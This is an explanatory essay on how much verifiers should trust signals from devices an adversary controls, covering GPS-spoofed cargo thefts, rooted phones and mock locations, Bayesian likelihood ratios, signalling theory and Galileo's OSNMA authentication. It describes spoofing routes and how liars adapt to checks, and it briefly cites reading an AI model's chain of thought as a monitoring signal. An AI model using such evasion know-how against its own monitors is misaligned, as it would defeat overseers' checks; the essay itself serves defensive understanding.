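# How far verification systems should trust signals from devices an adversary controls

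## What is a device-reported signal, and who controls it?

A device-reported signal is a reading or statement that one party receives from equipment another party controls. The tracker on a truck sends coordinates, a banking app sends details of the phone it runs on, and a camera writes the time into a photograph's file. Engineers also call this client-side telemetry. The verifier is the party that has to decide whether to believe the signal, and may be a bank's server, an inspector or a program that monitors an AI agent. The reporting party is the person, organisation or AI agent whose device or output supplies the signal. The two usually want the same thing, so the distinction matters mainly when the reporting party would benefit from the verifier believing something false.

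In one of the largest thefts of freight bound for data centers in the United States in 2026, someone falsified the tracking coordinates so that nobody could follow the load, according to an NBC News investigation. NBC reported that thieves had taken more than $100 million of such freight since June. RNTF's *Highway thieves are spoofing GPS to steal millions in data center-bound cargo* (2026), a post by a foundation that campaigns for sturdier navigation signals, reproduces Ars Technica's account of the investigation.

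Spoofing, which means making a receiver, a device or a verifier accept a false signal as genuine, accounts for only part of the $100 million. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit*, a summary of the same investigation, attributes the sum to interceptions by various methods, including hacked accounts and deliberate car crashes. Wilkins (2026), in *Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment*, describes two of the cases. A $10 million server rack heading for Texas vanished after a driver rammed its escort vehicle and an unknown person manipulated its GPS tracker. Equipment worth $13 million, heading for a site in Georgia, vanished after a similar ramming, but Wilkins mentions no false coordinates in that case. The FBI's public notice *Cyber-Enabled Strategic Cargo Theft Surging* (2026), which puts 2025 cargo losses in the United States and Canada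 at nearly $725 million, describes stolen accounts and altered paperwork at length but never mentions GPS.

An earlier theft shows more clearly how thieves can use a false position. In November 2024, two trucks left Laredo, Texas, with more than $1 million of tequila for a warehouse in Lansdale, Pennsylvania. According to CBS News' *Two truckloads of Guy Fieri's tequila vanished last year*, the logistics company had hired a trucking company, which passed the job to two others that were fronts for criminals. When the load didn't arrive on Wednesday, there were emails about a breakdown, a video of a stranded truck, and GPS tracking that put the truck near Washington, D.C., about where it should have been. On Monday, the tracking put it within a couple of miles of the warehouse. The thieves had sent the tequila to Los Angeles, where police later found 11,000 of the 24,000 bottles.

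In this case the verifiers were the logistics company and the tequila maker that relied on it, and the reporting party was the pair of fake carriers. The drivers thought they were hauling an ordinary load. The tequila maker's chief executive was not alarmed at first, partly because the tracking data matched the story of the breakdown. But the thieves supplied the emails, the video and the coordinates, so the agreement among these showed only that the thieves' story was consistent.

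### The path of a location report

CBS News did not report where in the system the thieves inserted the false positions. They could have done it at several points, because a location report goes through many steps between the vehicle and the verifier's screen.

GPS satellites broadcast timed signals, and a receiver in a phone or tracker calculates its position from their arrival times. Someone nearby with a transmitter, whether a stranger or the device's owner, can imitate those signals and cause a receiver that is working correctly to calculate the wrong position. Even an accurate reading can mislead a verifier who wants to locate freight, because it gives the position of the tracker, which may have been separated from the pallets.

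The receiver passes the position to the operating system, which supplies it to apps that request it. An app generally has no direct access to the satellite signals and relies on what the operating system provides. A rooted device is one whose owner has gained full control of the operating system and can therefore replace the position before any app receives it. Malicious software with the same control could do this without the owner's knowledge. An emulator is software that imitates a phone on another computer. It may have no satellite receiver, in which case the person running it chooses the position it reports.

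Nordic APIs' *When Your App Talks Back*, a developer guide to how apps communicate with servers, points out that people can install altered copies of an app even on phones that haven't been rooted. An altered copy can send coordinates that the operating system never gave it. Someone who has worked out the format of the app's messages can also send them from a script, possibly without using a phone.

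The message then crosses the network, normally under TLS, the encryption that also protects web browsing. TLS is good at keeping strangers out of the traffic between two endpoints, but it does much less against the phone's owner, who controls one of them. As Nordic APIs explains, the owner can set the phone to trust an additional certificate, which lets a program between the app and the server read and change the traffic.

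Finally, the report reaches a server, and people read it through an account on a web portal. Heavy Duty Trucking, a trade publication, reports that thieves use stolen portal logins to watch shipments in real time. The tracking firm's staff could presumably alter a record. The verifier's reference data are another weak point. According to the FBI, thieves who have taken over a real carrier's accounts also change its contact details with the federal agency that registers trucking companies. A broker who looks up the carrier there and calls the listed number may then reach the thieves.

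Other signals reach the verifier in much the same way, including EXIF data, the fields in an image file that record details such as the time, camera and location. A photograph may also sit in the owner's storage for as long as the owner likes before anyone submits it.

### Outsiders and owners

At almost every stage of that path, either of two quite different people might cause the falsehood, and a defence that works against one can be useless against the other.

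Suppose an outsider deceives an honest device owner. For example, a trucker wants the customer to know where the load is, but a thief's transmitter misleads the tracker. The manufacturer can build warnings into the receiver, and because the trucker and the customer are on the same side, the trucker will leave them on and phone in when the map looks wrong. Encryption also helps, because the thief does not have the keys.

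If the owner is the one deceiving the verifier, those protections don't help, because the owner controls all of them. The owner can ignore the warning, replace the app that would have raised it, or let their own program into the encrypted channel. Restraining the owner requires something outside the owner's control. This could be a key sealed in the hardware, as in attestation (a signed statement about a device's hardware and software), or a reading the verifier takes itself.

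In the cargo schemes that the FBI describes, the thieves start as outsiders and then become the reporting party. They trick a legitimate carrier into installing remote-control software, take over its accounts, and bid for real loads under its name. The broker is then dealing with a dishonest reporting party that has an honest company's history and credentials. The real carrier may learn of it only when brokers call about missing loads. Checking only whether the carrier is trustworthy would not protect the broker, because the carrier is honest but the thieves are using its accounts.

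Often the verifier cannot tell which kind of adversary it faces. TechSpot's *Cargo thieves are staging car crashes to steal AI data center hardware* (2026) relays a report by Wired on two thefts in California, in which cars struck the escort vehicles and the trucks drove on. Three people who work in freight security believed that the drivers may have been involved. Wired could not independently verify the incidents, and the cases remain unresolved. A tracker with a good alarm might have helped if the drivers were innocent, but if they were involved, the alarm was within the thieves' reach. A verifier with a lot to lose should probably plan for a dishonest owner, since defences against the owner tend to hold against outsiders too, while defences against outsiders often fail against the owner. Honest owners then have to put up with the extra defences.

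### Intact, authentic and false

Much of the confusion about device reports comes from treating three properties as one. Integrity means that nobody altered the message in transit. Origin means that the message came from the device or account it names. Truth means that the message's content is correct. Cryptography is very good at protecting integrity and verifying origin, but people who hear that a reading is "secure" or "authenticated" easily assume it is also true.

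Shirey's *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* defines data origin authentication as "the corroboration that the source of data received is as claimed." SynAc's online dictionary entry, *data origin authentication*, reproduces this definition, which covers the source of the data but not its content.

A made-up location report shows how the properties come apart. Tracker 17 sends a message giving its number, the time 14:00 and the position 38.9° north, 77.0° west, which is Washington, D.C. The truck is in Arizona. Before sending, the tracker combines the message with a secret key to compute a short tag:

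tag = F(key, message)

The server holds the same key, recalculates the tag from the message it received, and compares the two tags. If anyone had changed a digit in transit, the tags would differ, so the server can be confident of the message's integrity. Nobody could have produced a matching tag without the key, so the server can also be confident of the message's origin, as long as the key has stayed secret. Both checks pass even though the truck is still in Arizona, because neither tests whether the reported location is true.

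The cryptography is working correctly here. The function F computes the tag from only the key and the message, so the truck's actual location has no effect on the result. If a false radio signal or an altered operating system made the coordinates wrong before the tracker computed the tag, the tag protects those wrong coordinates on their way to the server just as it would protect correct ones.

Working systems have the same limit. In mutual TLS, a stricter arrangement in which the app also has to identify itself to the server with a private key, the server has some assurance that it is talking to the real app. But as Nordic APIs notes, a modified app still uses the same key. Attackers can also recover the key and use it elsewhere, in which case the check no longer establishes even where a message came from. With the hijacked carrier accounts, the account is genuine but different people are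 using it. An origin check ties a message to a key or a password, and tying it to a person takes a separate assumption.

Accurate location reports can also come from outside these systems. In September 2026, thieves stole two trailers, one with Nvidia branding, from the self-driving truck company PlusAI. The trailers contained 40,000 pounds of sand. *Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that police recovered them after a friend of a company executive happened to see them parked outside an office and sent a photo. The friend's tip was worth acting on because the thieves did not control the friend, who had no apparent reason to lie.

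### "Never trust the client"

Security engineers have a rule never to trust the client. The client is the program on the user's machine, and the server is the operator's computer at the other end. One of the bluntest statements of this rule came from online games, because their players had both the skill and the motive to cheat. In *The Laws of Online World Design*, a collection of maxims from people who built such games, Koster wrote, "The client is in the hands of the enemy." Koster (2008) later disclaimed credit for the line and thought the phrasing may have originated with Kelton Flinn, another game designer.

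In the game Ultima Online, the server told the player's machine to lower the light level, and the client dimmed the picture. Koster recalls in *CGDC Presentation* that players intercepted and blocked this instruction, which kept dungeons brightly lit for them and gave them a great advantage over everyone who hadn't tampered with the game. The designers had thought light levels were safe to leave to the client. The problem also applies to instructions, since a server that tells a client to do something can't be sure that the client did it.

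The rule is easy to follow when the server can work out a fact for itself. A bank does not ask the customer's phone for the account balance, and a game server can decide whether a sword hit its target because both exist only in the server's records. But a server cannot work out for itself where a truck in Arizona is, what a camera saw, or which software a phone is running, so it needs a report from somebody or something outside it. A verifier that refused every such report would avoid false ones but would know very little. Under the rule, a designer should not let the client's report settle the matter alone, but the rule does not specify how much weight the report deserves. That depends on its likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the signal is if the claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false.

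One compromise is to accept the device's report and then test it on the server. An anonymous reader's comment under Koster's *Never trust the client* gives World of Warcraft as an example, though the account is informal and hard to check. According to the commenter, the game let each client report its player's position because this made movement smoother. When cheats began to exploit this, the operator searched its movement logs for players who flew, teleported or ran faster than the rules allowed, and banned them in bulk. The bans also caught some honest players who had combined several legitimate effects and moved faster than the software treated as possible. The commenter also suggested that each client keep a detailed log for the server to inspect, but another reader objected that this only moves the trust from one part of the client to another.

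This kind of check catches only reports that cannot be true, so a competent liar will send plausible false ones. A search for impossible movement would not have flagged the tequila truck's positions, since a truck near Washington on a Friday can easily be in Lansdale by Monday.

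## When does a signal count as evidence at all?

A truck that had really broken down near Washington would have sent much the same coordinates as the ones the tequila thieves supplied. If a signal looks the same whether a claim is true or false, it can't help a verifier decide between the two. To count as evidence, the signal has to be more probable in one case than in the other, and the likelihood ratio measures how much more:

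likelihood ratio = P(signal, if the claim is false) / P(signal, if the claim is true)

A ratio above 1 counts against the claim, and a ratio below 1 counts in its favour. A ratio of exactly 1 should leave the verifier's belief unchanged. Milgrom (1981), in the economics paper *Good News and Bad News*, calls a signal neutral when it is equally probable whatever the truth is.

Bayes' rule tells the verifier how far to move. It is simplest in terms of odds, here the probability that the claim is false divided by the probability that it is true:

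odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

The formula doesn't include how detailed or well encrypted the signal is. Coordinates given to six decimal places have a ratio of 1 if a liar is as likely to send them as an honest driver is.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A bank receives location reports from its customers' phones, and 2% of the reports are false. The bank's app looks for signs that software is faking the phone's position and sends the bank a "fake location" flag if it finds any. The flag appears with 1% of true reports and 40% of false ones.

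The likelihood ratio of a flag is 0.40 / 0.01, or 40. Before the flag, the odds that a report is false are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. After the flag they are 40 to 49, which is a probability of 40/89, or about 45%.

Without a flag, the likelihood ratio is 0.60 / 0.99, or about 0.61. The odds that the report is false fall from 1:49 to about 0.61:49, and the probability from 2% to about 1.2%.

In whole numbers, 200 out of 10,000 reports are false, and 80 of those carry a flag. The other 9,800 are true, and 98 of those carry a flag. More than half of the 178 flagged reports therefore come from honest customers, even though the flag is 40 times as common among liars, because honest customers far outnumber liars. Whether a 45% chance of fraud justifies blocking a payment depends on what each kind of mistake costs the bank.

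In practice the bank would have trouble estimating the 40%. It can estimate the 1% from customers it has good reason to trust, but for the 40% it needs a sample of liars, and it only has the ones it has caught. If these are clumsier than the rest, as seems likely, the bank will overestimate how well its check works.

### When the liars adapt

The 40% figure also depends on the share of liars whose phones show the flag, which liars can change by acting differently. The table varies that share and keeps everything else in the example fixed.

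| Liars who show the flag | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Chance that a flagged report is false | Chance that an unflagged report is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40 | 45% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 20 | 29% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 5 | 9% | 1.9% |
| 1% | 1 | 2% | 2.0% |
| 0% | 0 | 0% | 2.0% |

Once liars show the flag as often as honest customers do, the ratio is 1 and the flag is no evidence of lying. If liars never show it, all 200 of them get through, and a bank that still blocks flagged payments harms only the 98 honest customers who were flagged. The bank might not notice, because flags would have fallen from 178 to 98, which looks like a fall in fraud.

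If the bank treated the flag as proof of honesty, the liars would have a reason to show it, and the ratio would climb back towards 1.

A clean report, one without a flag, still has some value as long as many liars are careless. In the example, it lowers the chance of a lie from 2% to 1.2% only because the check flagged 80 of the 200 liars, perhaps because they didn't know about it or didn't bother to avoid it. Once careless liars learn about the check, they can copy the careful ones, and a clean report loses its value. Its value can also fall without anyone learning about the check. If the bank closes the account of every liar it catches, only the liars its check misses remain, until new careless ones arrive.

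Keeping the check secret probably delays an adversary, and for longer if the verifier doesn't react visibly to each attempt. But Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, a paper on automated decisions about people who can change the data about themselves, argue that secrecy is not a robust solution. Details may leak, and outsiders can often work out the rule by watching which cases pass. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) models people who have to estimate an unpublished rule from whatever data they can get.

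### Incriminating reports and clean reports

In the original example, a flag multiplied the odds of a lie by 40, while a clean report reduced them by a factor of only about 1.65. The check would have to catch about 97.5% of liars for a clean report to be as strong as a flag. A flag can be strong evidence even if the check misses most liars, as long as honest users' phones rarely show it. The strength of a clean report depends on how few liars can produce one, and liars actively try to produce them.

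Incentives widen the gap between clean and damaging reports as evidence. Honest and dishonest customers both want to send a clean report, so the bank should expect one from anybody who can manage it. Few people would choose to send a report that damages them. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, MIT lecture slides on costless communication, describes a sender who always wants the receiver to think a little better of them than the facts justify. It seems that such a sender can credibly "confess" to being the lowest type, since nobody better off would want to do so. If a carrier's own tracker shows the truck 300 miles off its route, the customer should take it seriously for a similar reason.

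A report that damages the party making it counts as evidence only if the verifier has understood what that party wants. In the tequila theft, the thieves wanted time, and the emails reporting a breakdown gave them several days. The emails looked like an admission because carriers don't like to report delays. A party can admit a small fault to hide a larger offence. The report also has to come from the party it damages. If a thief uses a transmitter to make an honest driver's tracker show the wrong place, the false location is not an admission by the driver.

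A signal that damages the party reporting it is most useful when that party can't easily suppress it. This is one argument for reading an AI model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it acts or answers.

### When words cost nothing

Economists have studied what a receiver can still learn from a signal after the sender and receiver have adapted to each other. They look for an equilibrium, in which the sender chooses the best message given how the receiver will read it, and the receiver reads each message correctly given who sends it. How much the receiver learns depends mostly on how much the sender loses by lying.

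Cheap talk is a message that any sender can send, true or false, without effort or penalty, and that the receiver cannot check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982), the founding paper of this branch of the theory, showed that such messages can convey some information when the sender's interests partly match the receiver's, so the theory is often misread as showing that cheap talk never informs anyone. In equilibrium the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and more information can get through when the two sides' preferences are closer. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and repaired mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem itself is correct.

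A delivery can illustrate the standard example, which uses a scale from 0 to 1. Let t be how close a truck is to arriving, with every value equally likely, and let a be how ready the customer makes the unloading crew. The customer wants a to equal t because an idle crew is expensive. The carrier wants a to equal t + 0.1 because it doesn't want its driver to wait. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between a and the value it wants.

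If the customer believed exact figures, a carrier at 0.5 would report 0.6, so the customer can't trust them. But a coarser report can work, where the carrier says only "far" (t below 0.3) or "near" (t above 0.3). The customer responds to each message with the middle of its range, 0.15 for "far" and 0.65 for "near". A carrier at 0.1 would like the crew at 0.2, which is much closer to the response to "far" than to the response to "near", so the carrier tells the truth. The dividing line is at 0.3 because a carrier there would like the crew at 0.4, which is midway between the two responses.

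If b is the size of the bias (0.1 here), the line falls at 1/2 − 2b. The "far" range shrinks as b grows and disappears at b = 1/4. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) gives the same threshold, with cheap talk able to inform the receiver in this example only if b is below 1/4. Even then, it might not inform the receiver, because every cheap-talk game also has an equilibrium in which the sender's messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them.

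Unlike this carrier, the tequila thieves wanted the customer to stay calm wherever the truck was. Wolitzky gives this as a case where every equilibrium is uninformative, because the receiver has to accept or reject and the sender always wants acceptance. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves a similar result. If one message won more cooperation than another, every type of sender would send it, so the receiver could not use it to tell them apart. A bank that accepts or rejects a location is in much the same situation, since honest customers and fraudsters both want it to accept.

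Even a sender who only wants a sale can sometimes be informative about something else. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods and the buyer will take at most one. The seller doesn't care which one sells, so it can truthfully say which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Wolitzky doubts that such equilibria are robust, because a seller that slightly prefers to sell one good might recommend it regardless of quality. A fraudster might likewise be truthful about details that don't affect the fraud, but these are not usually the details the verifier needs.

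These results apply to people who have fully adapted, and many haven't. Kartik notes that senders in experiments often reveal more than the theory predicts. A verifier can benefit from that, but relying on it would be risky where the same people come back every day and a successful lie is worth a million dollars.

### When the verifier can check the facts

Suppose instead that the sender can keep quiet but cannot lie. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) considers a seller whose statements anyone can check for free after the sale. Lying is then pointless, so the seller only has to decide how much of the truth to tell.

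Grossman's example is a box that holds up to 100 apples. If the seller says "there are at least six apples in the box", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven could have said "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, a seller who says nothing must have an empty box. Buyers assume the worst quality consistent with what the seller has disclosed, so the seller does best to disclose everything.

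Milgrom reaches the same result with a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them but not misreport them. Milgrom points out that the result needs a strong assumption, which is in effect that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." In a variation, the buyer has time for only a few of the observations, so the salesman shows the most favourable ones. The buyer should then assume that none of the others is better than the worst one shown.

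Honest carriers' trackers lose contact in tunnels and when batteries die, so an honest carrier may have nothing to disclose for those hours. If trackers never lost contact this way, a gap in a truck's record would be nearly as incriminating as a confession. The likelihood ratio of a gap therefore depends on how often honest trackers produce one. A verifier who assumed the worst about every gap, as Milgrom's sceptical buyer does about withheld information, would be unfair to honest carriers with old equipment.

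The other difficulty is that checking a claim afterwards deters lying only if the liar can still be held responsible. Grossman's example is a diamond seller who guarantees the stone's weight in writing and has to take it back if the guarantee is false. The customer who hired the fake carriers could also check their claims afterwards, by waiting for the tequila to arrive, but by then the thieves had gone.

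Some cases fall between cheap talk and perfect disclosure. In *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, Green and Laffont (1986) study agents whose available messages depend on the truth about them, so that some can say or show things that others cannot. They work out when the revelation principle still holds if some lies are impossible. Under this principle, someone designing a set of rules needs to consider only rules under which everybody reports truthfully, which greatly simplifies the design.

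A verifier would like evidence that most honest customers can show and few liars can. Suppose the bank could ask for something that 95% of honest customers can show and only 5% of liars can, such as a code that a branch in the claimed city put on its wall that morning. When a customer shows the code, the likelihood ratio for a lie is 0.05 / 0.95, or 1/19, and the chance of a lie falls from 2% to about 0.1%. The code is therefore much stronger evidence of honesty than the absence of a flag. It becomes weaker evidence if liars find friends near the branch who will send it to them, so the verifier has to keep checking who can produce it.

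### When lying has a price

Most lies are possible but have some drawback for the liar. Kartik extends Crawford and Sobel's model by adding a loss for lying, equal to k times a measure of the distance between the claim and the truth. The sender wants to seem higher on the scale than they are, but a bigger lie brings a bigger loss. That loss might be the risk of a penalty after an audit, the work of falsifying records, or a dislike of lying.

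In the equilibria that Kartik studies, almost everyone exaggerates. The receiver expects this and discounts every claim, so exaggeration doesn't fool the receiver on average, but someone who tells the plain truth will seem worse than they are. If k is large enough, senders towards the bottom of the scale reveal where they stand, because each makes a different inflated claim. Senders near the top run out of higher claims to make and cluster on the highest ones, where the receiver can't fully tell them apart. The receiver therefore has most reason to doubt the best possible report.

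As k falls towards zero, the model turns into cheap talk. As k becomes very large, senders come close to telling the truth. Even a modest lying cost can let much more information through. In the example with the scale from 0 to 1, cheap talk conveys nothing once the bias b reaches 1/4, but with a lying cost, some information gets through as long as b is below k + 1/4. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* likewise finds that a very small cost restores some information, provided that it differs between types of sender, so a fee that honest and dishonest customers feel equally wouldn't work.

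Hardt and colleagues model a verifier's choice of rule as a game between two players. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant sees the rule and may change their own attributes, at a known cost, before Jury applies it. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so Contestant will make a change that turns a rejection into an acceptance if it costs less than 2. Jury wants its decisions to be right about the attributes Contestant started with.

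In their opening example, a school learns that children from homes with many books do better. If it uses this in admissions, parents can fill the attic with books that nobody reads. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the school wants families that started with at least 100 books, and that each extra book costs 0.1. If the school requires 100 books, a family with 81 will buy 19 more for 1.9 and get in. If it requires 119, a family with 100 will still buy 19, but a family with 99 would have to buy 20 for 2.0 and won't. The higher requirement therefore admits exactly the families the school wants.

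Hardt and colleagues prove that Jury can efficiently get arbitrarily close to the best achievable accuracy in this way when costs are "separable". Roughly, this means that each state has a value and the cost of changing states is the new value minus the old one, as with the books. For costs in general, they prove that even coming close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. They also tested their approach on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, where removing a harmful link defeats the purpose of a spammer's message. Their rule did better than a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and their cost estimate was quite inaccurate.

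The higher bar also burdens honest people. In the book example, a family that started with 100 books has to buy 19 useless ones to get what it already deserved. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) makes the same point with a bar that rises to 52, so that fully qualified people at 50 and 51 have to raise their scores to reach it.

The same reasoning applies to false reports, even though parents who buy books aren't lying. It suggests that a verifier should rely on signals that are hard to change and put little weight on those that are easy to change. Coordinates are a poor choice if the reporting party can type in any position, because reporting a false position a thousand miles away is then as easy as reporting one a mile away. Similarly, if books were free, any parent could meet the requirement, however high it was set.

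### Ten signals from one phone

A verifier may try to compensate for weak signals by collecting many of them. This works very well if the signals are independent, because their likelihood ratios can then be multiplied under Bayes' rule. Ten signals with a ratio of 1/2 each would together have a ratio of 1/1,024.

Signals are independent here if, once you know whether the claim is true, learning one doesn't help you predict the others. Milgrom assumes this for the salesman's data in the version where the buyer has time for only a few observations. It is a poor assumption for ten readings from one phone, because the phone's owner can alter all of them wherever the phone is.

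Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the bank's app runs ten checks and honest phones always pass all ten. Of the 200 liars in 10,000 reports, 30% fully control what the phone reports and pass every check. The other 70% each have an even chance of passing any one check, regardless of how they do on the others. If the bank studies one check at a time, it will find that 65% of liars pass. Multiplying ten 0.65s together gives about 1.3%, so the bank expects about 3 of the 200 liars to pass all ten checks.

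In fact, about 60 phones that falsify their signals will pass all ten checks. A phone with ten clean results has about a 0.6% chance of being one of them, while the bank's multiplication would have put the chance at about 0.03%. Running a hundred such checks would hardly help, because the same 60 phones would pass those too.

Multiplying the ratios can also be unfair to honest customers. Someone with an unusual phone might set off four flags for a single innocent reason. If each flag has a ratio of 40, a bank that treats them as independent will multiply the odds of a lie by 2.56 million.

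Extra signals from the same phone are still useful because a liar may forget to change one of them, and a contradiction between two readings is a good reason to investigate. Agreement between readings is much weaker evidence, for the same reason that a clean report is weaker evidence than a flag.

Adding a second source helps more if somebody else controls it. Wolitzky describes two senders who both know the truth and a receiver who has a response that both senders would hate. If the receiver uses that response whenever their reports disagree, each sender can do best by telling the truth. *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021) finds that when neither of two senders wants exactly what the receiver wants, and lying itself has some downside for them, they convey some information in every equilibrium. Both results depend on the senders choosing their reports separately. A phone's position, clock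 and network name don't meet that condition when one person can set all three.

Suppose the bank also asks for a record from a shop's card terminal in the city where the phone is supposed to be, and only one in twenty of the 60 remaining liars could arrange a false one. Only 3 would then get through, a reduction that ninety more checks on the phone could not have achieved.

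## What does a reported GPS position prove?

On a phone that hasn't been tampered with, the location sent to the bank starts in a satellite receiver. A Georgia Tech (2026) article on shipping explains that each satellite's signal includes the time it was sent and data about the satellite's orbit, and that the receiver measures how long the signal takes to arrive.

The travel time multiplied by the speed of light gives the distance to the satellite. An error of a millionth of a second shifts that distance by about 300 metres, and most receivers have cheap clocks. The receiver therefore treats its own clock error as one more unknown:

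measured distance to a satellite = true distance from x to the satellite + c × b

Here x is the receiver's position, c is the speed of light and b is the clock error, which is the same for every satellite. The position has three coordinates and b is a fourth unknown, so the receiver needs at least four satellites.

A GPS receiver calculates its position the same way regardless of who sent the signals. Civilian GPS signals typically have no encryption or authentication (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026, *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*), and their format is public. They are also extremely weak by the time they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can overpower them. The transmitter can send noise, which jams the receiver so that it loses its position, or imitation signals, which the receiver then uses to calculate its position.

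### False signals and false coordinates

Software can also falsify a position without involving the receiver. *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2025) notes that Android has a mock-location feature that lets developers test their apps without travelling. An app that receives a mock position gets coordinates that no radio measurement produced, even though the phone's receiver may have the correct position.

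An outsider can usually fake a GPS position only by transmitting false satellite signals, but a phone's owner will generally find it easier to change the coordinates that the software reports. A bank worried about its own customers should therefore expect most faked positions to come from altered software, and better receivers would help it very little. They would help a ship's crew near a war zone a great deal, because most of the faking there is likely to involve false signals.

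### What a receiver can check

An imitation has to overpower the genuine signals, so an unusual change in signal strength is a warning. *OSNMA*, by Pirsiavash, Broumandan and Kennedy, describes a Norwegian field trial in which the strength of the false signals fell by about 10 decibels, a tenfold drop in power, during one attack. Buildings and bridges also change signal strength, so this check will raise some false alarms. False signals often disturb the clock error b as well, and a receiver that has been keeping good time, or has another source of time, can notice a sudden change in b. iTeh Standards' *Space*, a summary of a European standard for timing receivers, lists signal monitoring and consistency checks alongside message authentication, since each covers gaps in the others.

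A receiver that can see more than four satellites can recalculate its position with some of them left out and check whether the result changes, a technique called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). It can also compare its GPS position with one from a separate system, such as Europe's Galileo. The two will disagree if a transmitter imitates only one system. But Liu and Papadimitratos have shown that one attacker can imitate several systems together, so that they all give the same wrong position.

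Liu and Papadimitratos extend RAIM to the other signals a phone picks up. Their method divides the distance measurements from satellites, Wi-Fi access points and mobile masts into many subsets and calculates a provisional position from each, with an estimate of its uncertainty. It then compares these positions with each other and with data from the phone's motion sensors. Some earlier methods checked satellite positions against Wi-Fi but assumed the Wi-Fi signals were genuine, so they failed if an attacker falsified both. Liu and Papadimitratos assume that any wireless source may be false, but that the attacker can't remove every genuine one. In their experiments, their method improved detection accuracy by up to 62% over the methods they tested it against.

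The method needs plenty of masts and access points, which limits it mostly to towns. More importantly for a bank, Liu and Papadimitratos assume that the attacker cannot alter the algorithm that calculates the position. That assumption is reasonable when the attacker is someone with a transmitter, but not when the attacker is the phone's owner. An owner who controls what the phone reports can make up the Wi-Fi list and motion readings to match the coordinates, so comparing them has the same problem as the ten checks on one phone.

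A verifier can also use its own server to check positions for impossible movement, as World of Warcraft's operator reportedly did with its players. A phone that reports being in London at noon and in Sydney at one o'clock has sent at least one false position, whether the cause was a transmitter sending fake GPS signals, an altered operating system or a fault. This is one of the few checks that work against both fake signals and altered software, although it doesn't identify which position was false.

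### Galileo's message authentication

The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Receiver Guidelines* (2024) define OSNMA, which Galileo now offers, as a way for users to confirm that navigation data came from Galileo and that nobody has modified it. Navigation data is the message in the signal, which includes the satellite's orbit and clock corrections.

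OSNMA works by releasing its keys late. A satellite broadcasts its navigation data with a short tag, which works like the tag on Tracker 17's location message except that the receiver doesn't have the key yet. The satellites broadcast the key later, and the receiver uses it to check the stored data and tag. A forger can also learn the key at that point, but a receiver should no longer accept new tags made with it.

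The receiver also has to know that the key is genuine. Galileo's operators generate a chain of keys by applying a one-way function to each key to produce the next, and the satellites release the keys in reverse order. Anyone can apply the function to a newly released key and confirm that it leads back to a root key, which Galileo has signed. Nobody can feasibly run the function backwards to find the key that will be released next. With this design, users have no secret keys to store. EUSPA, the European Union's space agency, presents this as an advantage for adoption in *Galileo to be the first GNSS to offer authentication service worldwide* (a GNSS is a satellite navigation system).

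OSNMA became operational on 24 July 2025. Since December 2025, all newly registered trucks and buses in the European Union have needed a tachograph with OSNMA, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). A tachograph records a driver's working time, so the driver or employer may have reason to falsify the records. OSNMA makes it harder to feed the device forged satellite messages, but the Service Centre acknowledges that it does not prevent spoofing. Another safeguard has to stop the vehicle's operator from altering the device. The Service Centre also plans to add authentication for GPS navigation data.

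Pirsiavash and colleagues, who work for the receiver maker Hexagon, tested a prototype in Calgary. It authenticated the data 99.87% of the time over 24 hours on a rooftop, but less than 79% of the time on a drive through downtown, where tall buildings interrupted reception. A verifier therefore shouldn't treat missing authentication as a sign of dishonesty, because an honest receiver downtown would often fail to authenticate the data.

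In the Norwegian trial, OSNMA flagged the signals whenever the attackers fabricated the navigation message or the authentication data. When they rebroadcast genuine signals, the messages passed OSNMA's checks, but the receiver calculated a false position. Pirsiavash and colleagues describe this as the expected behaviour, and the equation for measured distance shows why.

Suppose someone receives genuine signals at place A and rebroadcasts them, with a total delay D, to a receiver at place B. For every satellite, that receiver measures

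distance from A to the satellite + c × (b + D)

The delay is the same for all the satellites, so the receiver attributes it to its clock and calculates that it is at A, with a clock error of b + D. berthub.eu's *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing, aka Galileo's Authentication Algorithm Part 3* says that the delay "falls out of the equation". The tags still match because the messages are authentic. OSNMA authenticates the messages, but the position also depends on the signals' arrival times, which the receiver has to measure itself.

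An accurate clock can reveal the delay in a rebroadcast signal, but OSNMA doesn't require one. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)* says the receiver's time must agree with Galileo's to within 30 to 300 seconds, depending on the mode. That is close enough to reject tags made with keys that are already public, but a rebroadcast can be delayed by far less.

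Galileo's planned Signal Authentication Service is meant to cover the distance measurement as well. Receivers time a signal by matching it against a known pattern, which is public in open signals. The new service encrypts the pattern on one of Galileo's signals. Users will download encrypted pieces of the pattern over the internet and unlock them with keys that OSNMA releases later. According to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway*, internal testing began in December 2025, and the encryption should cover nearly the whole constellation by the end of 2026. Encryption should make it much harder to build a false signal from scratch. A rebroadcast genuine signal would presumably still contain the right pattern, so receivers will still need to monitor their clocks.

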